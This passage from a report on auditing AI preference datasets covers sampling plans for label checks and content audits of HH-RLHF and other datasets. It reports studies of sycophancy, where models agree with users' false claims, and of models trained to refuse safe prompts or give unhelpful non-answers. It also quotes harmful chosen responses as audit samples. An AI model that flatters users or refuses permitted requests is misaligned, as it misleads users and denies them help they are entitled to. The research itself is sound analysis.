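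Smaller samples give much rougher estimates. For a batch of 1,000 labels with a 5% error rate, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from 100 checks and 2.75 points from 200. With a 10% error rate, the margins are about 5.5 and 3.75 points. A team that checks 100 labels from such a batch and finds a 5% error rate can't tell whether the true rate is closer to 1% or 9%.

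### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Acceptance sampling comes from industrial quality control, and the US military used it to check equipment on delivery. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, defines the main terms. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a batch with the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a batch with the unacceptable rate.

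Suppose a company receives labels from a vendor in batches of 1,000, and considers an error rate of 2% acceptable and 5% unacceptable. Under a single sampling plan, auditors check a fixed number of labels and accept the batch if they find no more than a set number of errors. Under a double plan, they start with a smaller sample and draw a second only if the first is inconclusive. The table gives the exact risks for two plans that Klie and colleagues propose for these limits.

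| Plan | Rule | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Check 245 labels. Accept if 8 or fewer are wrong. | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| Double | Check 144 labels. Accept if 3 or fewer are wrong and reject if 10 or more are. Otherwise check 144 more and accept if the total is 9 or fewer. | 3.0% | 8.9% |

A caption in their paper gives the size of the single sample as 425. With 425 checks and the same limit of 8 errors, auditors would reject about half of all batches with 2% errors, so the number is almost certainly a misprint for 245.

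If 2% of the labels are wrong, auditors using the double plan can accept about two thirds of batches after the first 144 checks, and they average about 190 checks per batch, fewer than the single plan requires. At a 5% error rate, they average about 255 checks, slightly more than the single plan requires, unless they stop the second sample as soon as they find the tenth error.

Under a sequential plan, auditors decide after every label whether to accept, reject or continue. They track the ratio of the probability of their results at the unacceptable error rate to the probability at the acceptable one. A wrong label multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and a correct label multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. For risks of 5% and 10% in a large batch, they reject when the ratio rises above 18 and accept when it falls below about 0.105. They can accept after 73 correct labels in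 a row, and each wrong label postpones acceptance by about 30 checks. Four errors in the first 28 labels are enough to reject. If the ratio is still between the limits at the single plan's sample size, they can stop and use that plan's rule.

Klie and colleagues find that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate. They tested their sampling plans on the CoNLL-2003 news reports, in which 6.4% of test sentences had a label error, and on the IMDB film reviews, where they used an error rate of 2.0%. They drew samples 1,000 times for each dataset and counted the checks required.

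| Dataset | Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Usual decision | Single plan | Sequential plan, capped | Estimate with an interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 2% and 5% | Reject | 278 | 98 | 288–443 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 1% and 3% | Reject | 585 | 92 | 803–1,389 |
| IMDB | 2% and 5% | Accept | 305 | 155 | 260–501 |
| IMDB | 1% and 3% | Inconclusive | 682 | 462 | 992–1,993 |

The sequential plan saved the most checking on CoNLL-2003 because that dataset's error rate is well above both unacceptable rates. With limits of 1% and 3%, IMDB's error rate falls between the two, so auditors would check hundreds of reviews and might then either accept or reject the dataset. The comparison with intervals also depends on Klie and colleagues' chosen margins of 2 points for the looser limits and 1 point for the stricter ones. A team that could tolerate a wider interval would save less checking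 by switching to acceptance sampling.

An accepted batch can still have too many errors. Suppose that 90 of a vendor's 100 batches have 5% errors and the other ten have 2%. Under the single plan, the company would accept about nine of the bad batches and nearly all of the good ones, so almost half of the accepted batches would be bad. The probability that an accepted batch is good depends on the quality of what the vendor sends as well as on the consumer's risk, though Klie and colleagues write as if the consumer's risk alone determined it.

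Instead of returning a rejected batch, the company can have every label in it checked and corrected. The average error rate in the labels it ends up with is then A × p × (N − n)/N, where A is the chance of accepting a batch, p the vendor's error rate, N the batch size and n the sample size. Under the single plan, this average never exceeds about 1.6%, whatever the vendor's error rate, provided the checkers make no mistakes.

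### Checking suspicious labels more often

A random sample contains few of the labels that auditors most want to examine. Suppose the team with 20,000 preference pairs has a classifier that flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. Unknown to the team, 30% of the flagged labels are wrong, and so are 2% of the other 19,000. That makes 300 + 380 = 680 wrong labels, or 3.4% of the dataset.

The team draws 200 pairs at random from each group, a design called stratified sampling. On average it will find 60 errors among the flagged pairs and 4 among the others. Dividing 64 by 400 gives an error rate of 16%, almost five times the true one, because half of the sample comes from the flagged pairs, which make up only 5% of the dataset.

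To correct this, the team weights each checked pair by the number of pairs it represents. A flagged pair represents 1,000/200 = 5 pairs, and an unflagged one represents 19,000/200 = 95. The estimate is 60 × 5 + 4 × 95 = 680 wrong labels, or 3.4%, with a margin of about 1.9 percentage points.

A simple random sample of 400 pairs would have given a margin of about 1.8 points, so stratifying did not improve overall precision. Most of the uncertainty comes from the large unflagged group, where one more error would raise the estimate by almost half a point. But the team now knows the error rate among flagged pairs to within about 6 points. A simple random sample would have included only about 20 flagged pairs, giving a margin of about 20 points. The stratified sample is therefore much more useful for deciding whether relabeling the flagged pairs is worth the money.

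Both overall margins use the textbook formula, which understates the uncertainty here. With 4 errors in 200 checks, the exact interval for the unflagged group runs from 0.5% to 5.0%, so the true rate could be further above the 2% estimate than the textbook margin allows.

To get the most precise overall estimate, the team should divide its checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In this example it assigns about 60 checks to the flagged group and 340 to the rest, which lowers the margin to 1.5 points. The team has to guess the error rates beforehand, perhaps from its pilot. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the team weights the results correctly.

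*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) updates these guesses as the audit proceeds and uses intervals that remain valid however often the auditors look at the results. If auditors recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stop when they like the answer, the chance that it misses the true rate rises above 5%. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate within 2 points, compared with 814 when it chose records at random. Choosing where to look helps little when all the groups have similar error rates. On a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, it reduced the number of checks only from 293 to 281.

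The wildlife records also show why auditors may want to sample more heavily for some kinds of error than others. The species diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels but 4.94 with the experts' labels. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the records, while confusing two common species may hardly change the score. Similarly, a company may care more about dangerous responses labeled safe than about safe ones labeled dangerous. It can treat responses labeled safe and those labeled dangerous as separate groups and estimate an error rate for each.

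Sampling probabilities can also vary from item to item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from a safety model. Posts without a score get the day's median, and every post has some chance of selection. Dividing each result by that chance corrects for the uneven sampling, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

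Unequal weights usually reduce precision, and Pinterest reports an effective sample size to show by how much. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the 400 preference pairs, with weights of 5 and 95, it is 221, which is too low because the formula doesn't account for how much the two groups differ. The actual margin of error is about what 360 random checks would give.

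Auditors can't skip the unflagged labels, because assuming they are all correct can overstate accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested product labels with several language models and first reported 92.6% accuracy by assuming that every uncontested label was correct. When experts checked samples of those labels, the estimate fell to 90.5%. Even this may be slightly high, because it treats the error rate as zero for labels on which the models were unanimous. Experts found no errors in the 100 of these they checked, but a sample that size can't rule out a 3% error rate, which would lower overall accuracy by about another percentage point.

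Errors may even be concentrated among labels that match the output of an automated check. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) includes an audit of transcripts that mark who is speaking in a lesson. Among the labels on which the transcript and the researchers' software agreed, 3.5% of the teacher labels and 56.5% of the student labels were wrong.

### Labels that share an annotator, prompt or conversation

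Errors often come in groups. An annotator who misreads the scale may reverse hundreds of labels, and an ambiguous prompt can cause the same mistake in every pair built from it. This can affect the margin of error, depending on how the auditors draw their sample.

Suppose 20 annotators each labeled 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs, and one reversed every label while the others made no mistakes. The error rate is then 5%. If auditors draw 400 pairs at random from the whole dataset, they will find about 20 errors, and the ordinary confidence interval is valid. If they instead choose four annotators at random and check 100 pairs from each, they have an 80% chance of missing the annotator who reversed the labels and reporting no errors. Otherwise they will report an error rate of 25%. Both samples have 400 checks, but the second contains only four independent pieces of information, because each annotator's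 labels are either all right or all wrong.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to adjust depends on how researchers designed the sample or experiment. Similar errors by the same annotator are not enough to require an adjustment. Auditors need to adjust if they sampled whole annotators, prompts or conversations. They also need to adjust if they want to draw conclusions beyond the dataset, such as about the vendor's other annotators, because the annotators in the dataset are then a sample from a larger group.

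Preference data can be heavily clustered. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowd workers produced about 80% of the data in an early Anthropic preference dataset, and that a conversation typically contained about four comparisons. Auditors can save reading time by sampling whole conversations and checking every comparison in them, but the later comparisons in a conversation add less information than comparisons from new conversations would.

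When each cluster has the same number of labels, k, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. At r = 0 the clustering does no harm, and at r = 1 each cluster counts as a single check. With 100 conversations of four pairs and a correlation of 0.3, 400 checks are worth about 210 independent ones. Auditors don't know r beforehand, but they can estimate it from a pilot.

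*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for clusters of any size. It adds a term to the usual variance of the average for each pair of items in the same cluster. The term is positive when both items fall on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by just 10%.

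These adjustments are unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Auditors who have sampled four annotators and want to generalize to others should include more annotators, even if that means checking fewer labels from each, because a better formula can't fix the problem.

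### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

The calculations so far assume that auditors always recognize a wrong label and never fault a correct one. When wrong labels are rare, even a small rate of auditor mistakes can badly distort the estimated error rate. Suppose auditors catch 90% of wrong labels but also fault 5% of correct ones. If they checked all 20,000 pairs, they would catch 612 of the 680 wrong labels and fault 966 of the 19,320 correct ones. They would report 1,578 errors, a rate of 7.9% instead of 3.4%, and most of the labels they faulted would be correct.

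If they know how often they make each kind of mistake, they can work backwards. Let c be the share of wrong labels they catch and f the share of sound labels they fault. The expected observed rate is c × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate), so

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

An observed rate of 8% gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, but the arithmetic is the same for human coders.

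When few labels are wrong, the corrected error rate depends much more on f than on c. If the auditors actually fault 7% of sound labels instead of 5%, the corrected rate falls from 3.5% to 1.2%. If they catch only 80% of errors instead of 90%, it rises only to 4.0%. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one post in 1,000 breaks a rule. A labeler that wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000 will then be wrong about roughly half of the posts it flags. Pinterest therefore adjusts its labeling instructions mainly to reduce false alarms.

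The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the uncertainty in the observed rate by c − f. With 400 checks, the corrected estimate is 3.5% ± 3.1 points, even if the auditors know c and f exactly. In practice they have to estimate both from labels whose correct value they already know. Lee and colleagues' formula adds this uncertainty to the total:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/s + t² × c(1 − c)/w] / (c − f)²

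Here q is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of labels checked, and s and w the numbers of sound and wrong labels used to estimate f and c. With 200 sound labels and 100 wrong ones, the margin grows to about 4.6 points, which is larger than the estimate, so the audit couldn't rule out that the dataset has no errors. The term for sound labels is about 200 times as large as the term for wrong ones. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial to find out which kind needs more checks, and when the error rate is low, most of the checks should go to sound labels.

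If auditors can barely tell wrong labels from sound ones, c − f is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. The estimate is negative when the observed rate is below f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers raise similar points, sets negative estimates to zero. It also bootstraps whole papers and the classifier's two accuracy rates, so its intervals reflect both clustering and uncertainty in those rates.

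The correction works only if c and f are the same in the audit as in the trial. Auditors who measured their mistakes on easy pairs will underestimate f for hard ones. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the labeler's accuracy on a random part of the sample itself, drawn with the same probabilities.

Auditors can usually do better by removing false alarms than by subtracting an estimate of them. In a sample of 400 pairs with an observed error rate of 8%, auditors fault 32 labels, about 19 of them wrongly. If careful adjudicators review all 32 and clear those 19, 13 errors remain, or about 3.2% of the sample. Dividing by c to allow for missed errors brings the estimate back to about 3.5%, now with a margin of only 1.9 points if c is known.

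Missed errors are harder to measure. Of the 368 labels the auditors passed, only one or two are likely to be wrong. If the adjudicators recheck 100 of them, they will probably find no errors, but up to 3% of the passed labels could still be wrong, which is nearly as many errors as the audit found. The team can estimate c with less work by adding pairs whose labels it has deliberately reversed and counting how many the auditors catch, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

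## What have content audits of preference datasets found?

An error rate measures how many labels break the rules, but it doesn't describe the responses that correct labels teach a model to prefer. Three research teams have coded those responses, and all three examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). One checked whether the chosen responses are harmless, another looked for the human values they involve, and the third asked whether annotators favored responses that agree with the user.

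### Are the "harmless" responses harmless?

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) audited HH-RLHF, which developers had already used to train more than 200 models. They believe it was the first outside audit of a preference dataset.

About 73% of the dataset comes from crowd workers who asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. The audit focused on the "harmless" portion, for which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses, without a definition of harm. The dataset marks the other response as "chosen" because a model should learn to prefer it.

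Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to form three categories, then coded a random 10% of the 42,000 chosen responses.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The response refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | A user calls old people a burden to society, and the model replies that this sounds unfair | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The response is nonsense, repeats the question, shows no understanding of it or asks for more information | A user asks for a list of perverse words and gets a placeholder | 44.5% |
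| Harmful | The response answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority | A user asks about paying an illegal immigrant off the books, and the model says where to buy a slave | 43.7% |

Workers could follow their instructions and still produce these results. In one pair, a user claiming to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. One response suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing, and the other asks, "Don't you have any homeless friends you can choose from?" A worker who picked the false accusation as more harmful did the job correctly, and the dataset therefore marks the question about homeless friends as chosen.

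The collection method probably made such pairs more common. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the workers' choices made these conversations more harmful, so later pairs often came after a conversation had already turned bad. The Anthropic researchers thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other teams to have users mostly choose the response that improves the conversation.

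Chehbouni and colleagues coded only the chosen responses, so their codes don't establish their conclusion that annotators had no harmless response to choose in 43% of the conversations. If a worker misread the task and picked the less harmful response instead of the more harmful one, the dataset would mark the more harmful one as chosen, and the rejected one might be harmless. Coding both responses would show which pairs had two harmful responses and which had a reversed label.

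### How far to trust the 11.8%

Sampling error is small. With about 4,200 responses drawn at random, the 95% margin on the 11.8% figure is about one percentage point.

Coder error is a bigger problem. The coders were the paper's authors, and in the main audit each conversation had only one coder. An appendix reports a second coding of 400 conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Given how common each category was, this means the two sets of codes matched for roughly 70% of the conversations. Data this unreliable don't meet Krippendorff's standard for drawing even tentative conclusions.

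The two codings produced similar totals, which Chehbouni and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. There were 184 and 183 unhelpful responses, 162 and 170 harmful ones, and 54 and 60 acceptable ones. (The second set adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.) But if kappa for "acceptable" alone was also 0.50, only about 32 responses were coded as acceptable both times. The finding that acceptable responses are a small minority is therefore more reliable than the code given to any single response. A developer who kept only the responses coded as acceptable would probably keep many that another coder would reject.

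Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. "Acceptable" includes refusals made for safety reasons, while "unhelpful" includes failures to understand the question. Early chatbots often answered offensive requests with replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand", and a coder can't tell from the text whether that is a refusal or a failure to understand. When asked about the "gayest" thing it had seen, the model defined the word in terms of stereotypes and then said it still didn't understand. One coder marked this reply as harmful and the other as unhelpful.

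The categories also don't cover good answers to innocent questions. Some workers wrote prompts that weren't provocative, such as whether time flows only forward. A correct answer to that isn't a refusal, a warning, a failure or a harmful opinion. The three shares add up to 100%, so coders must have put any such answers into a category that didn't fit.

The unit of coding is also unclear, because the paper sometimes refers to coding the chosen response and sometimes the whole conversation. The two responses in a pair share all the earlier turns, which tend to be the harmful ones that workers had selected. Coders who judged whole conversations would therefore find more harm than coders who judged only the final response.

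### Did the dataset ever promise acceptable responses?

The workers compared pairs of responses for harmfulness, and their choices were meant to train models to make the same comparison. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study that used the same task, describes training a model on such pairs to give lower scores to more harmful responses. A chosen response can be harmful and still correctly labeled if the rejected one was more harmful, as with the two answers to the warfarin user. The 88% of responses that weren't acceptable therefore shouldn't be counted as label errors. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that their categories ignore whether a response was less harmful than the alternative.

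Their standard is still fair for developers who treat the chosen responses as good examples. Many first train a model to imitate the chosen responses and only then use the comparisons, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their training experiments. The first step leaves out the worse alternative, so a model trained on a response that asks about homeless friends simply learns to write similar ones.

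BeaverTails, a later safety dataset, records both safety and preference judgments. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. They judged about 45% of the preferred answers harmful, close to the 43.7% in the HH-RLHF audit. Unlike HH-RLHF, BeaverTails includes the safety labels, so a developer can remove the harmful answers before using the rest as examples.

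### Identity terms and the dataset's influence

Chehbouni and colleagues also searched the prompts for 50 words that describe groups of people. "Old", "young" and "American" were relatively more common in the helpful portion, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless portion. When they filtered out prompts containing any of these words, they removed about 4% of the training data.

A word count needs no human judgment, so it doesn't have the reliability problems of the other codes. But it can't distinguish a prompt that insults Muslims from one that asks about Ramadan. A model might learn to associate the word itself with refusal, and in the training experiments, refusals of safe prompts did vary widely between groups.

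To see how other researchers used the dataset, the team surveyed 100 papers that cite it, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. They dropped four that they couldn't access or that hardly mentioned the work. Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Only 16 are in the published list under "use the dataset", eight for safety and eight for testing training algorithms. The rest cite it as background.

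About half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and many treated it as an unavoidable consequence of safety. Chehbouni and colleagues think the data may be partly responsible. If nearly half of the chosen "harmless" responses fail to answer, a model trained on them could become less helpful even if the two goals don't conflict. This is plausible, but it can't be tested by surveying citations. The papers were also selected by a ranking that favors prominent work, so they don't represent everyone who used the data.

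### Which values do the responses involve?

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, built their categories from philosophy instead of from the data. They searched nine journals for "human value", screened 2,326 articles and kept 120 that they judged relevant to AI. They identified each article's dominant value and grouped these values into seven categories. Five coders then applied the categories to 6,501 randomly chosen texts from HH-RLHF, each a conversation and a response.

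| Value | Share of coded texts |
|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate practical use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Before the main coding, all five coders independently coded the same 200 texts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. This is above the usual threshold of 0.80 and is far better evidence of reliability than most dataset papers offer. The result shows that five people who had practiced together and discussed the categories could apply them consistently.

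Alpha measures agreement on only those 200 texts. The coders then worked separately on their assigned texts, met regularly to check one another's work, and refined the codebook when problems came up. Alpha therefore applies to an earlier version of the codebook, and Obi and colleagues didn't report a second test that would show whether the coders had begun to apply the codes differently. Alpha is also weak evidence of agreement on the rarest value, justice and rights, because 200 texts would contain only about six cases of it. And it doesn't measure how reliably outsiders could apply the written definitions alone.

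Validity is the more serious problem, because the codes seem to reflect the subject of the user's request more than the values in the response. When one user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, the model suggests describing women as "Wombo". The coders filed this under civility and tolerance, although the response shows neither. Obi and colleagues cite it as an example of unethical content among the chosen responses, but a reader who saw only the totals would count it as promoting civility.

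The team then trained a classifier on the codes and applied it to the whole dataset. The chosen and rejected texts had almost identical distributions of codes. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, information seeking for 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice and rights for 1.76% of both.

The method could hardly have detected a preference for one value over another, so these figures don't show that annotators had none. The two texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the final response, so a code based on the request will be the same for both. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, while the average HH-RLHF prompt, including earlier turns, is about 155 tokens long by Chehbouni and colleagues' count. If the software cut off the end of long texts, as it usually does, many of the responses being compared never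 reached the classifier.

The classifier's errors are another reason to treat its totals with caution. It labeled 1.76% of texts as expressing justice and rights, little more than half of the 3.1% that people found in a random sample of the same dataset. The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the margin on the human figure is only about 0.4 points. In a check of 500 outputs, 84% were correct overall, which is too low for measuring a value that appears in 2% or 3% of texts.

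Overlapping categories may explain the classifier's weak results on empathy (an F1 of 0.63) and well-being (0.65) better than the scarcity of examples, which Obi and colleagues blame. The classifier did best on justice and rights (0.88), even though it had only about half as many examples for that category. A request from a user with anxiety for help being around other people could fit under empathy, well-being or information seeking, but the coders had to choose one.

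### Did annotators prefer responses that agreed with users?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, comes closest to explaining annotators' choices because it codes both responses for something that can differ between them. It tested a common explanation for sycophancy, which is that language models tell users what they want to hear because annotators reward agreement and models learn to supply it.

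Agreement is difficult to judge because it is often right. If a user correctly says that whales are mammals, the more agreeable response is usually also the more accurate one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had a language model code each claim the user made and the response to it. The model gave the claim one of seven validity labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, and scored the response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. Fixed rules then combined the two codes to flag inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, and inappropriate pushback, such as challenging a true one.

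They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. HH-RLHF provided 18,060 pairs, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, provided 12,759. Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses, provided 10,964 examples, or 32,891 pairs.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
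|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference in agreeableness | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Difference in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for appropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were slightly more likely to endorse something they shouldn't have, but also less likely to challenge a user who was right, and the second difference was twice as large.

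The results vary with the type of claim. When the user made a valid factual claim, the difference in agreeableness was 14 to 15 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters apparently rewarded agreement with these invalid claims. The other two figures may be due to chance, because the study reports any group with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size the margin of error is more than ten points.

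Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way a project collects its data affects how much annotators reward agreement. Community Alignment sought annotators with diverse values, while Chatbot Arena voters picked whichever answer they liked. This may be right, but the datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the responses. Several of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, which had the most favorable result. For HH-RLHF, the paper describes only the instruction to choose the more helpful response. If the sample also included the harmless portion, the results mix choices made under two different instructions.

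### Checks on the sycophancy codes

The researchers compared the language model's inappropriate-agreement flags with human labels in two rounds. In the first, three of the researchers labeled 299 responses independently, then discussed their disagreements before finalizing their labels. The model matched the majority label on 275 responses (92%). It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, and 24 others. In the second round, five experts decided together on labels for 99 new items, and the model matched 92 of them. The researchers acknowledge that agreement among people who have discussed their answers doesn't measure reliability.

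Both rounds mainly tested the yes-or-no flag, but the headline result depends on which of two responses is more agreeable. The evidence on that comparison comes from two other language models that coded many of the same pairs. Any two of the three models gave the same answer (first, second or tie) for only 54% to 61% of pairs, with kappas from 0.29 to 0.41. Kappas for the flag were somewhat higher, from 0.39 to 0.52, but the main model flagged 42% of responses and the others only 31% to 32%.

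All three models still found that preferred responses were more agreeable on average in every dataset, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which model did the coding. However, all three used the same instructions and could share a mistake. The size of the difference is less certain, because coding mistakes make it look smaller than it is if they are unrelated to which response annotators preferred. With codes this inconsistent, the true preference for agreement, which the study describes as weak, could be noticeably stronger.

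### What the codes reveal about annotators' reasons

These methods can recover little about a single choice, as the detective pair shows. Chehbouni and colleagues' categories classify the chosen response as harmful, but there is no code for the rejected one to compare it with. Both responses would probably get the same value under Obi and colleagues' categories, because both answer the same request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scores could well tie, since both responses go along with the plan to frame someone. The worker may have thought a second false accusation would do more damage, or may have found the other response too odd to be dangerous.

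The sycophancy study can show that preferred responses tend to be more agreeable across thousands of pairs, but not that annotators chose them for that reason. An agreeable response may also be clearer, longer or more complete, and the study didn't hold those qualities constant. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would need pairs that differ only in whether the response agrees with the user. They could also ask annotators to record their reasons when they choose, though people don't always know why they prefer one answer to another.

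## Is disagreement between annotators error, unclear rules or a difference in values?

Annotators can disagree because of error, unclear rules or different values, or because some of them have no settled view. The cause can't be identified from the votes alone. Suppose a response warns which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and three of five annotators call it harmful while two call it safe. The two may have misread the response, or the rule may not cover warnings. All five may have understood the rule but differed over how much risk a useful warning justifies. Some may have picked an answer only because the form required one, and might answer differently if asked again.

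### Four explanations for one split vote

The case for treating disagreement as noise rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Developers can therefore get better labels without finding out why anyone went wrong. Majority voting works for questions with an answer that anyone can check, such as whether every sentence of a poem starts with g. It makes labels worse when most people make the same mistake. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right on an item, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

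Unclear instructions produce that kind of shared or systematic mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a policy that prohibits "offensive language" without specifying whether a teacher may quote it. Careful annotators will disagree about such quotations, and hiring more of them won't settle the question. The best reason to suspect the instructions first is that a team can rewrite a rule in an afternoon and see whether the disagreement goes away.

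Some disagreements between annotators would remain however the rules were rewritten. Researchers call this human label variation when the annotators have valid reasons for their different labels. For example, whether a joke is offensive depends partly on what people value. If 60% of a community finds it offensive, a majority vote labels it offensive and discards the judgment of the other 40%. A developer who treats those minority votes as mistakes gets a cleaner dataset, but one that misrepresents the people who will use the model.

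The last explanation, which comes from survey research, is that annotators may have no settled opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on decision-making found that people also construct preferences while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. Annotators are more likely to do either when the form has no "unsure" option.

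These explanations predict different things, so a team can test them:

| Explanation | The same annotator sees the item again | The team clarifies the rule | Annotators read each other's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Usually corrects the slip | Little changes | The person who slipped withdraws the label |
| Unclear rule | Gives the same answer | The split shrinks | They find that they read the rule differently |
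| Different values | Gives the same answer | The split remains | They understand each other and still differ |
| No settled preference | Often gives a different answer, especially if the wording changes | Depends on whether the rule supplies an answer | They may adopt whichever reason they read last |

### Do annotators give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining preferences without checking that the responses they combine are preferences at all. They looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs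 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The threshold makes these percentages hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. If such shifts follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however careful the annotators are.

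Many of the pairs also weren't repeats. In PRISM, 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same response both times. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different responses, almost always to the same prompt, and may have liked one better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are considered. It is 55% in an appendix that applies the same similarity cutoff to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs.

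The best evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
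| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

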